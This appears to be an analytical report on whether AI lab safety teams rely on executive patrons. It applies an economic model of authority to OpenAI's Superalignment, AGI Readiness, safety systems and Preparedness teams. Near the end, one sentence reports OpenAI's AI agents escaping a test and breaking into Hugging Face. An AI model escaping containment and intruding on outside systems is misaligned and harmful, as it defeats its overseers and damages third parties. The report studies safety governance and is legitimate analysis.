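# How much AI lab safety teams depend on executive patronage for their influence

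## What executive patronage means and how it could be detected

Companies that develop advanced AI systems employ people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm those systems could do. Their teams have names such as alignment, preparedness, responsible AI and AI ethics, and "safety team" here means any of them. For products already on the market, safety teams build filters that catch dangerous requests and close the loopholes ("jailbreaks") that let users get around a chatbot's rules. They also work on risks from new and future systems. They test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, study the inner workings of neural networks, and look for ways to supervise systems that may come to know more than their supervisors.

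Safety teams seldom own a product, so they usually have to persuade whoever makes the final decisions about it. An executive patron is a senior leader who uses personal standing to get a safety team resources, access or a hearing. The patron may head the team, or may be a founder or chief executive who takes an interest in it. There is nothing improper in this, but the team loses the benefit of that standing when the patron leaves. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts how OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders had left. A patron exit, when a patron leaves, moves to another job or loses power, gives outsiders a rare chance to see what the team can do without that person and how far it can rely instead on structures that outlast any one executive, such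 as board committees, release rules and legal duties.

AI ethics staff at technology companies describe their teams as dependent on executives. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 of them from eight companies between February and July 2023. Interviewees at several of the companies credited particular leaders with providing the money and headcount that got their teams started, and one said that such teams exist at "the whims of people in power". Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar views in 25 interviews. One former engineer complained that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that stood in the way of a launch. The interviewees were mostly ethics workers at large, established technology firms, and they spoke before the recent growth of formal safety rules at the leading AI developers.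 Their testimony is good evidence that insiders feel dependent on patrons, but it doesn't show how much influence a team loses when a patron leaves.

### Five channels of influence

"Influence" is too vague a word to compare across companies. Splitting it into five channels makes the comparison easier.

- Resources are staff, money and computing power. Some of the interviewees in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that a leader's backing let them take on costly work such as building new datasets.
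- The reporting line is the chain of managers above the team. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president whose new job covered research as well. TNW described the memo in which Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, announced the change to employees.
- A say over release is the power to delay, change or block the decision to put a model into use, inside the company or outside it. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership can override the group, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers by a nonprofit, recommends that OpenAI remove that power.
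- Access to information is knowing what the company is building and what its tests have found. When OpenAI's board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, it cited a lack of trust that Altman would share safety-relevant information candidly, as Lawfare recalled.
- Protection from dismissal is what lets staff deliver bad news and keep their jobs. A trust-and-safety worker whom Ali and colleagues call Dave left a company after realising that he might have to act as whistleblower with nothing to shield him.

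A team can gain influence through one channel while losing it through another, so a team's closure is less conclusive evidence about influence than it seems. When a team closes, its work may end too (dissolution) or pass to other people (dispersal), who may have more or less influence than the old team had.

### A model of authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a way to distinguish influence that depends on a boss's favour from influence held by right. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and it belongs to an office or a body, whoever fills it. Real authority is actual control over the decision. An executive who signs whatever the safety team puts forward has formal authority, while the team has real authority.

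In their model, a boss hires a subordinate to look into at least three projects that look identical to both at first. Each project has one payoff for the boss and another for the subordinate, and at least one would be so bad for either of them that neither wants to choose at random. Both can put effort into learning the payoffs. The boss learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing; the subordinate learns them with probability e. The subordinate may then propose a project, and whoever holds formal authority chooses.

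A boss who knows the payoffs picks the option she prefers. If she doesn't know them, she does best to approve her subordinate's proposal, since her own choice might turn out worse. The subordinate's real authority comes from her approving proposals without knowing the payoffs.

In an AI company, the boss would be an executive, the subordinate would be a safety team, and the projects would be ways of handling a new AI model: releasing it now, releasing it with extra safeguards, or holding it back. Another quantity, β, measures how well the executive's preferred project suits the team. In the simplest version, where only two projects are worth considering, β is the probability that the executive and the team prefer the same one. A patron is an executive with a high β.

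If the executive holds formal authority, the team gets its way with probability

Eβ + (1 − E)e

The executive knows the payoffs with probability E, and then the team is content only if the two happen to agree. Otherwise the team prevails if it has found out enough to make a proposal. If the team holds formal authority, the probability becomes

e + (1 − e)Eβ

Now a team that knows what it wants simply chooses it. Only an uninformed team has to fall back on the executive's advice. (Aghion and Tirole write both expressions as the subordinate's expected benefit, minus the cost of effort.)

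In this example, E = 0.6 and e = 0.7 stay fixed while an unfriendly executive with β = 0.3 replaces a friendly one with β = 0.9. With the executive in charge, the team's chance starts at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. The other figures follow in the same way.

| | Executive holds formal authority | Team holds formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly executive (β = 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Unfriendly executive (β = 0.3) | 0.46 | 0.75 |
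| Fall at the patron exit | 0.36 | 0.11 |

These numbers are illustrative and describe no real company, but the pattern behind them is more general. When β changes, the team's chances change by E times as much if the executive has the right to decide, but only by (1 − e)E times as much if the team has it. So with e = 0.7, formal authority reduces the team's exposure to a new boss by 70%. The same right gives much less protection to a team that rarely finds anything out.

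Subtracting one formula from the other gives the value of formal authority to the team, eE(1 − β). In the example, this is 0.04 under the friendly executive and 0.29 under the unfriendly one. So a formal right looks nearly worthless while the patron stays, and a team with a devoted patron has little reason to use up goodwill on winning one. Until the patron left, an outsider who watched the team succeed could hardly tell whether the patron or the rules were responsible.

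Holding E and e fixed probably understates the contrast. Aghion and Tirole treat effort as a choice, and in their model a boss whose aims differ from her subordinate's has more reason to investigate for herself. The subordinate expects her to overrule him more often, so he puts in less work. An unfriendly executive would push a team without formal authority below 0.46. A team with formal authority, however, has more to gain from investigating when it trusts the executive's choice less.

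What the team tells the executive changes too. Suppose it has information that would make it easier for her to investigate. A team without formal authority gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, because a better-informed executive is also better able to overrule the team. In the example, the team would share it with the friendly executive (0.9 against 0.7) but not with the unfriendly one (0.3 against 0.7). A team with formal authority always gains from sharing. Real safety researchers may feel bound to warn whoever is in charge, but the result suggests that after a patron leaves, the new executive could know less about risks than the old one did.

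The model fits AI companies badly in at least two ways. It assumes that doing nothing earns the boss zero, so an ignorant boss rubber-stamps the proposal. At a company with a finished AI model, the alternative to the safety team's proposal is usually to ship, which may earn a great deal. An executive who has not studied the risk may launch anyway, and a team without formal authority then needs its patron even more than the formula implies. One applied scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues recalled the brief for a major launch three months away: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

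The other difficulty is that a safety team's formal authority may itself depend on executives. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the claim that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. A boss can delegate only informally, through a promise that both sides keep because breaking it would leave them worse off later. On this view, a safety team's "right" to block a release is a promise from the people who could withdraw it. Whether it counts as structure rather than patronage depends on who can change it and how hard that is. A rule that the chief executive can easily rewrite offers little more than patronage does, while one that only an independent board or a legislature can change is closer to what Aghion and Tirole meant by formal authority.

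### The patron-exit test

Under this model, if patronage matters most, a team's influence should fall when its patron leaves, even if the committees, procedures and written rules stay the same. If structure matters most, influence should survive the patron's exit but change when the rules are rewritten, even if every executive stays. The most useful cases are therefore those in which either the patron or the rules change, but not both. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger lines, and all four kept their chief executives.

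A patron's exit rarely gives a clear test of whether a team depended on them, because a change of strategy can both drive out the patron and close the team. OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026 came ahead of an expected stock-market listing. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company described the changes as streamlining, and that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". By one count, twelve executives had left that year. With so many departures, one will fall close to almost any team closure by chance. A patron may also resign because the team has already lost its influence, in which case the decline began before the exit. It helps to know whether teams with no connection to safety shrank at the same time, and whether the patron left for reasons unrelated to the dispute. A departure due to illness or retirement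 would be a better test than a resignation in protest.

Patrons also build structures, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. Some of the ethics staff in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues described a product review that began as voluntary, with staff "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. It later became compulsory, with support from leadership. If such a review survives its sponsor's exit, it passes the test as structure, even though it might never have existed without the sponsor. A review could also pass the test at first, then be abolished by the sponsor's successor a year later.

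A team without formal authority can look institutionally secure when its executive is merely inattentive. In the model, if the new executive is unfriendly but too busy to look closely, so that E is 0.2 instead of 0.6, the team falls only to 0.62, from 0.74 under a friendly executive who is just as busy. That drop of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 drop with formal authority in the worked example. The team's lack of formal protection will show at the first launch the executive cares about.

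People who leave unhappy have more reason to speak in public than colleagues who stay, which biases the record towards stories of lost influence. Legal agreements bias it the other way. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The net direction of the bias is unknown and may differ between companies.

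Patronage is hard to detect mainly because outsiders seldom see decisions being made. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagreed about whether that arrangement still amounted to a team. Early that month OpenAI had also slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. TNW noted that the company had not said who made the decision, so outsiders could not tell whose influence had led to it. Insiders sometimes can't tell either. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they often had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions.

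### What the public record can prove

Company announcements are good evidence of when a team existed, who led it, and what the company promised, but poor evidence of whether the company delivered. A pledge of computing power shows what leaders were willing to say at the launch, but confirming that the team received it requires other evidence.

Leaked memos reveal more about how the company works day to day. Chen's memo of July 2026, reported by Wired, shows that the reporting line changed and gives the official reason, which was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics expected a team inside the research division to have less leverage to delay a product. Judging whether the change had the stated effect or the one critics expected would require evidence from later launches.

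People who write resignation letters sign their names, take some personal risk, and have usually seen the company's decisions firsthand. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Such a statement is strong evidence of why the writer left and how the company looked to them, but weaker evidence of other people's motives. It can also help with the timing problem, because a letter that describes months of decline is evidence against the exit having caused the decline.

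Safety frameworks, the published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides, are the best source on formal authority. They often show that people outside the executive suite have little of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents of twelve companies. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only OpenAI and the Korean firm Naver scored above 25% on having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. The review favours separating the people who assess risk from those who decide, which banks call the second line. Its scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a committee that exists but appears in no framework receives no credit. Companies may also not yet have put their written rules into practice. In 2026 OpenAI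 told the Future of Life Institute that it was still implementing its framework. Frameworks can also be unclear even to a close reader. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is the nearest thing to a common questionnaire on safety teams. The institute asks each company to name any team that works mainly on technical safety research, describe its mission, separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Yearly headcounts would track the resources channel very well, but companies mostly decline to give them. In the summer 2025 survey, xAI reported three people on AI safety engineering and one on product safety, the Chinese developer Zhipu called the matter confidential,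 and OpenAI reported "multiple teams" without giving a number. A year later, Zhipu, now trading as Z.ai, reported a Safety Center of more than ten people, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts.

Participation is voluntary and uneven. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement, reports that five companies took part in the winter 2025 edition. Five of nine answered in 2026. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) lists xAI, which had given the most exact figures the year before, among the four that did not respond. Outsiders who want totals have to estimate them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

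Survey answers also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's entry in the 2026 index lists Johannes Heidecke as leader of its Safety Systems group. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and published the index in July, the month news broke that Heidecke was leaving.

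## OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, about seven months after it released ChatGPT. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and the team's task was to find a way to do this for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. In its launch post, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI acknowledged that the usual training methods, which rely on people judging a model's answers, would stop working because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The company gave itself four years to find better methods.

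The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale. It first had to work out how to train such a system on tasks that people struggle to grade, partly by having other AI systems help the graders. It would then search the trained system automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its inner workings, and train some models to be misaligned on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. The team needed the company to provide a lot of computing power for this work, well beyond what it spent on salaries.

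Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team. Leike already ran OpenAI's alignment team, and most of its members moved with him, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Sutskever made superintelligence alignment his main research interest, and as a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, he was an unusually senior patron for a safety team.

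### The 20% promise

OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for superintelligence alignment over four years. Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", but the commitment was looser than it sounded.

The promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", meaning by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. OpenAI set no yearly schedule for the four-year period, so it could supply most of the computing power shortly before the middle of 2027. The promise was also for work on a problem rather than for a particular team, since OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI named nobody to track how much it supplied and set no penalty for falling short.

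The team didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had promised it. A Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), cited a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it at the end. Superalignment lasted a little over ten months. By the time it closed, it would have been due about 4% of the July 2023 base at an even 5% a year, or less than 1% at 1% a year.

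Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20%. On the most generous reading of the promise, OpenAI had already fallen far short. Their accounts don't show whether the company broke the promise as written, because a team receiving 5% a year would also have been nowhere near 20%. The answer depends on how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it went to superintelligence alignment, and neither number is public.

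OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Five US senators also asked whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that summer that the company would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). A day later, Sam Altman wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

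Altman was partly right, since the launch post never reserved all the computing power for one team. But he and Kwon also broadened what the computing power was for. In 2023, OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to making ChatGPT safer and to tackling problems such as misuse and bias. If all safety work counts toward the target, the company can meet it partly with work it needs to do anyway to sell its products.

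### Who turned down the requests

OpenAI gave its research teams computing power from a budget it reassessed every quarter. Between budget rounds, teams could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

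Despite the shortage of computing power, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back more ambitious ideas.

All these people spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike backed up the central complaint under his own name, writing when he left that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled for compute. His account and theirs aren't fully independent, because they all concern the same team and may reflect the same conversations inside it. Still, the agreement between a named co-leader and half a dozen others is good evidence that the team got less than it asked for. It is weaker evidence that executives singled the team out. Kahn gave no figures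 for how often other research groups were refused, and at a company short of chips, they could have been refused often too.

### A patron exit six months before the resignation

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to remove Altman, and personally told him of the decision. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman returned. Sutskever then left the board. He formally remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work. Some press reports said he was leading Superalignment remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it.

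So Sutskever's patronage ended in November, six months before he left OpenAI in May. During those months, the team kept its other leader and its written promise of computing power. The period therefore comes close to showing what happens when a safety team loses its patron but the rules stay the same.

Five of Kahn's sources said the problems with computing power got worse after November. They explained that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough "political capital" to win the argument over how to allocate it. One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had had these problems from the beginning.

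Both accounts can be true if a shortage that began in July worsened in the winter. Still, if Sutskever, a co-founder with a board seat, couldn't get his team's requests approved in the autumn of 2023, his patronage helped the team less than the launch suggested. He was the team's patron for only about four months, enough for one or two quarterly budget rounds, so there is little to compare the later period with.

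The way Sutskever lost his standing complicates the case further. An executive's retirement would only have left the team without an advocate, but his fall also left it linked to a failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, β (how well the boss's preferences suit the team) may have fallen below its level before Sutskever took up the cause. No public evidence shows that executives held his vote against the researchers. But even if the team did lose influence in November, one can't tell how much of the loss came from losing a patron and how much from that patron having been Sutskever.

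### Resignations and dispersal

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 in a friendly post, reprinted by Fortune (2024). He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised his doctorate, gave Bloomberg a harsher account of the split, saying that Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and Altman did not. Hinton did not work at OpenAI, so this is an informed friend's opinion. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a breakdown of trust at the company but gave "a big new vision" as his reason for leaving, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

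Leike resigned the same week and explained why on Friday 17 May. He complained about the company's priorities as well as computing power, and ended by asking employees to change its culture (Goldman, 2024). He soon joined Anthropic, a rival developer. Since he described trouble going back months, the team's decline must have begun before the May resignations, possibly with the events of November.

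OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and would reassign them within the company. Replying to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for a different approach to safety research, with "a very tight feedback loop", more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones.

In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considers a reasonable argument for that arrangement, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Model builders may find it harder to ignore a colleague on the same project than a separate group that studies hypothetical systems. But a researcher with a product deadline may stop working on problems that no current product has, and Superalignment's problem was almost entirely of that kind.

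John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report carried by techyes. Schulman had supported Altman in November, so the work appeared to have a patron about as senior as Sutskever, without his liabilities. If it had lacked only a well-placed patron, it should have recovered. But OpenAI did not re-form the team under Schulman, and he left for Anthropic in August. He wrote on leaving that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason. He had the role for less than three months, which is too little time to judge what he could have obtained.

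### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 after losing trust in the company's leadership. That August, he told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and that only about 16 were left.

Kokotajlo's estimate that the original 30 fell by 14 is plausible. Fortune named eight people who had left, including Schulman. Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself bring the total to eleven, if all of them were among the 30.

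The starting figure is less reliable. Superalignment alone had about 25 members when it closed, plus its two leaders, so the figure allows for only about three other people in the whole company. Kokotajlo must have used a narrow definition of AGI safety or left out some of the team. He had also left OpenAI four months earlier, as a critic, and probably relied on former colleagues for the later figure. Counting who remains from an earlier group also misses anyone OpenAI has hired since. The estimate is good evidence that many experienced people left in a short time, but it doesn't show that OpenAI halved its safety effort.

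### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, had worked at OpenAI for over six years, at first on policy research. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he told executives and the board how prepared the company and the rest of the world were to handle increasingly capable AI. On 23 October 2024, he announced that he was leaving that week and that his team would split up.

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely than he could inside the company, to be less biased, and for others to see him as independent. Another reason was that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

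The letter is much gentler than Leike's posts, but it should be read with some caution. Brundage thanked Altman and Kwon for comments on earlier versions, and OpenAI had offered funding and early access to models for his next venture, which he had not yet decided whether to accept. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, sounded less content when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The company had let her and her colleagues look for other jobs there, but she saw none where she could do the work she wanted, so she left. Brundage also called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction", while Campbell had worried that the members who arrived after November 2023 lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

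The team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Brundage helped hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team that OpenAI later disbanded too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

No executive above Brundage is on record as a patron comparable to Sutskever. Murati comes closest. Fortune (2024) described her as an arbiter between safety and commercial staff, and she announced her departure a month before Brundage announced his. But she had also helped refuse Superalignment's requests, and there is no evidence that she protected AGI Readiness in particular.

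A patron needs standing beyond the job of running the team, and there should be some sign that they used it to get the team something. Otherwise every team leader counts as a patron, and every team that closes after its leader leaves confirms the patronage explanation. Brundage had long service and good access to the board, but it is unclear what he used them to get for his team. The team's closure as soon as he left is better evidence that it lacked structure, since OpenAI had no known rule requiring anyone to advise the board on readiness and did not appoint a successor.

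The break-up may also have begun before Brundage left. He wrote that economic research had been part of his team "until recently", and Altman had announced Mission Alignment's leader four weeks earlier. Brundage might have told the company he planned to leave by then, in which case it was preparing for his exit. If not, his departure can't explain the reorganisation.

The economists' move does fit patronage, since they had a senior executive ready to receive them and moved as a group, while the rest scattered. But a company can use economic research in its dealings with governments and customers, so a commercial motive would have produced the same result.

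### Whether OpenAI would have cut the work anyway

Commercial pressure could account for what happened to both teams, regardless of who led them. Fortune (2024) reported that by September 2024 OpenAI was shifting from pure research to selling products and seeking new capital at a valuation of $150 billion. Campbell also described the shift toward products in court. Long-range safety research brought in no revenue and needed some of the same chips as the products.

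This explanation fits the closure of AGI Readiness better than patronage does, since that team closed without any clear loss of a patron above it. It also fits the fact that Superalignment stayed closed when Schulman, a co-founder in good standing with Altman, briefly took over its work.

This explanation fits the launch less well, because ChatGPT was already a commercial success when OpenAI set up Superalignment and promised it expensive computing power. Good publicity may have been one motive, and recruitment was another, since the launch post also advertised jobs. But Sutskever's interest is the most obvious reason the company chose this problem and committed so much to it.

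The events of November 2023 are consistent with both explanations, lost patronage and commercial pressure. Sutskever lost his standing in the same weeks that Altman's opponents lost seats on the board, so the team's patron and the resistance to a more commercial strategy weakened together. Computing budgets for long-range research unrelated to safety would help distinguish the two. If those budgets fell as steeply as Superalignment's that winter, Sutskever's absence would matter less. On the evidence available, his patronage probably explains why Superalignment began so ambitiously, while commercial pressure better explains why OpenAI rebuilt neither team.

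### The two teams on the five channels

Neither team is known to have held formal authority through any of the five channels. The 20% promise came closest to formal authority, but nobody on the Superalignment team could enforce it.

| Channel | Superalignment | AGI Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | About 25 staff at the end; a quarterly computing budget, with frequent refusals of extra capacity | No known promise of staff or computing power |
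| Reporting line | A board member as co-leader until November 2023; refusals came through the vice-president of research | Brundage advised executives and the board directly |
| Say over release | None on record | Advice only |
| Access to information | No known dispute, apart from Sutskever's own loss of access | Enough for Brundage to judge the company's readiness |
| Protection from dismissal | No special protection on record | No special protection on record |

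Brundage's staff influenced releases despite their lack of formal power. He credited the teams he had led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its flaws, and with driving its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. OpenAI kept publishing system cards after the team closed. Superalignment had less to offer at a launch because it worked mainly on problems that models did not yet pose.

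Staff on both teams who wanted to speak out were in a weak position. Kahn reported that until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused would forfeit their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, and those who signed and then criticised the company could lose it too. Altman said he had not known of the provision and the company had never enforced it. The news site Vox exposed the terms that month, and within days OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. Sutskever and Leike had both left by then.

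## OpenAI's safety systems and Preparedness teams, 2023 to 2026

Superalignment and AGI Readiness dealt mostly with AI that nobody had built yet, while OpenAI's safety systems and Preparedness teams worked on models the company was about to release. The safety systems team looked for ways to make models behave safely, such as scoring their answers against written rules during training. Preparedness assessed whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards to prevent it. OpenAI wanted this work done for every major launch, so the two teams had a regular role in its business that the long-range teams lacked.

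The leaders of OpenAI's safety systems and Preparedness teams changed often, but the company kept testing its models and publishing the results. These teams therefore give better evidence than Superalignment does about whether safety work can continue without a particular person behind it.

### Who led the teams

| Team | Leader | Period | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | Unclear |
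| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | July 2024 to spring 2025 | Unclear |
| Preparedness | No publicly named head | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | Unclear |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 | Unclear |
| Preparedness | Separate leads for each type of risk | By August 2026 | Saachi Jain |
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | Unclear |
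| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Unclear |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain (at first as interim head) | From July 2026 | Mia Glaese |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to February 2026 | Unclear |

The many gaps in the last column make it hard to say how far any of these leaders stood from the chief executive, or who above them might have acted as a patron. There is also little sign that the leaders had much standing beyond their jobs, though Madry and Weng came closest. In May 2024 OpenAI put both on a new safety committee led by board members, according to McKay's *OpenAI Forms Safety and Security Committee*. Madry moved to other research two months later, and Weng left the company in November.

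Unlike the other two teams, Mission Alignment had the job of promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. It had no research programme or promise of computing power comparable to Superalignment's, although TNW calls it that team's successor. It was closer to AGI Readiness and took over some of that team's projects.

OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment after 16 months and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Achiam resigned about five months later, in early July 2026, four days before the news that Heidecke was leaving, according to Gizmodo. Sam Altman, who had announced Achiam's appointment, was chief executive throughout. If Altman was the team's patron, he stopped backing it while still in office, which a test based on departures would miss. Otherwise, the team may never have had a patron.

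### The merger of July 2026

Before the merger, Glaese was a vice-president of research and OpenAI's head of alignment. The memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put her in charge of the safety teams as well and expanded her title to vice-president of research and safety. That same week, Heidecke told staff he was leaving, WIRED reported on 10 July. Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

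Glaese in turn reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A concern that Jain's staff raise through the normal chain therefore passes through two research executives before it can reach Altman. According to TNW, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

WIRED reported that the reorganisation came before Heidecke's departure, so his leaving is unlikely to have caused it unless he had told his managers of his plans well in advance. He may have left because of the merger, but Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was trimming safety procedures to launch products faster. Heidecke had been at the company since 2021 and had run safety systems for two years.

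Chen argued that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Safety staff who join a project early can change how a model is trained while changes are still easy to make. If they first see the model shortly before launch, fixing a serious problem may mean retraining it and missing the release date, so they have to make a much stronger case. Short release cycles make this worse because they leave less time for a final check.

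Critics worry about what happens when early advice fails. Glaese is now responsible both for research and for the people who check the safety of its results. If a test suggests that a model needs another month of work, she can settle the matter herself, and executives outside research may never learn that there was a disagreement. If a separate safety chief were overruled, at least someone else would have heard the argument. Critics also point out that the research division sets much of the pace that Chen cited as the reason for the merger.

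Aghion and Tirole's model helps show how both arguments can be right. Early involvement should raise e, the chance that the safety team learns what it needs to know. It probably also raises E, the chance that the executive does, because Glaese now oversees the work from both sides. Suppose e rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and E from 0.6 to 0.8. The team's chance of getting its way then rises from 0.82 to 0.90 with a friendly executive (β = 0.9), but falls from 0.46 to 0.42 with an unfriendly one (β = 0.3).

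Integration can thus give a safety team more influence while making that influence depend more on one executive. The gap in influence between having a friendly boss and an unfriendly one grows from 0.36 to 0.48. Glaese's background in alignment may well make her a friendly boss. The larger risk would come with her successor, who would hold the same position under the new structure.

### Departures across the company

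Several other people in safety or ethics roles left at about the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Without other context, these departures and those of Heidecke and Achiam look like a purge of safety staff.

But leaders on the commercial side were leaving too. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Fidji Simo, who was second only to Altman and left for health reasons. Greg Brockman was assembling a new leadership team ahead of the expected stock-market listing. One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, but did not name any. With so much turnover elsewhere, the safety exits are weak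 evidence that OpenAI had turned against safety in particular.

How OpenAI filled the vacancies may be more informative. It announced a new revenue chief, hired from the security company Wiz, when it announced the old one's departure. For safety systems, it appointed an interim head and began a search, and Axios mentioned no replacement for Bakalar. OpenAI may have cared more about the revenue job, or it may only have known for longer that it would need to fill it. Little is public about what Bakalar's office could do, so its influence before and after Bakalar's departure can't be compared.

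### Whether Preparedness still exists

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the account for TNW in August without first asking OpenAI for comment, which TNW later acknowledged. OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

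Neither side disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI added that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (models' ability to speed up the development of better ones). All report to Jain, whom the company now called "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

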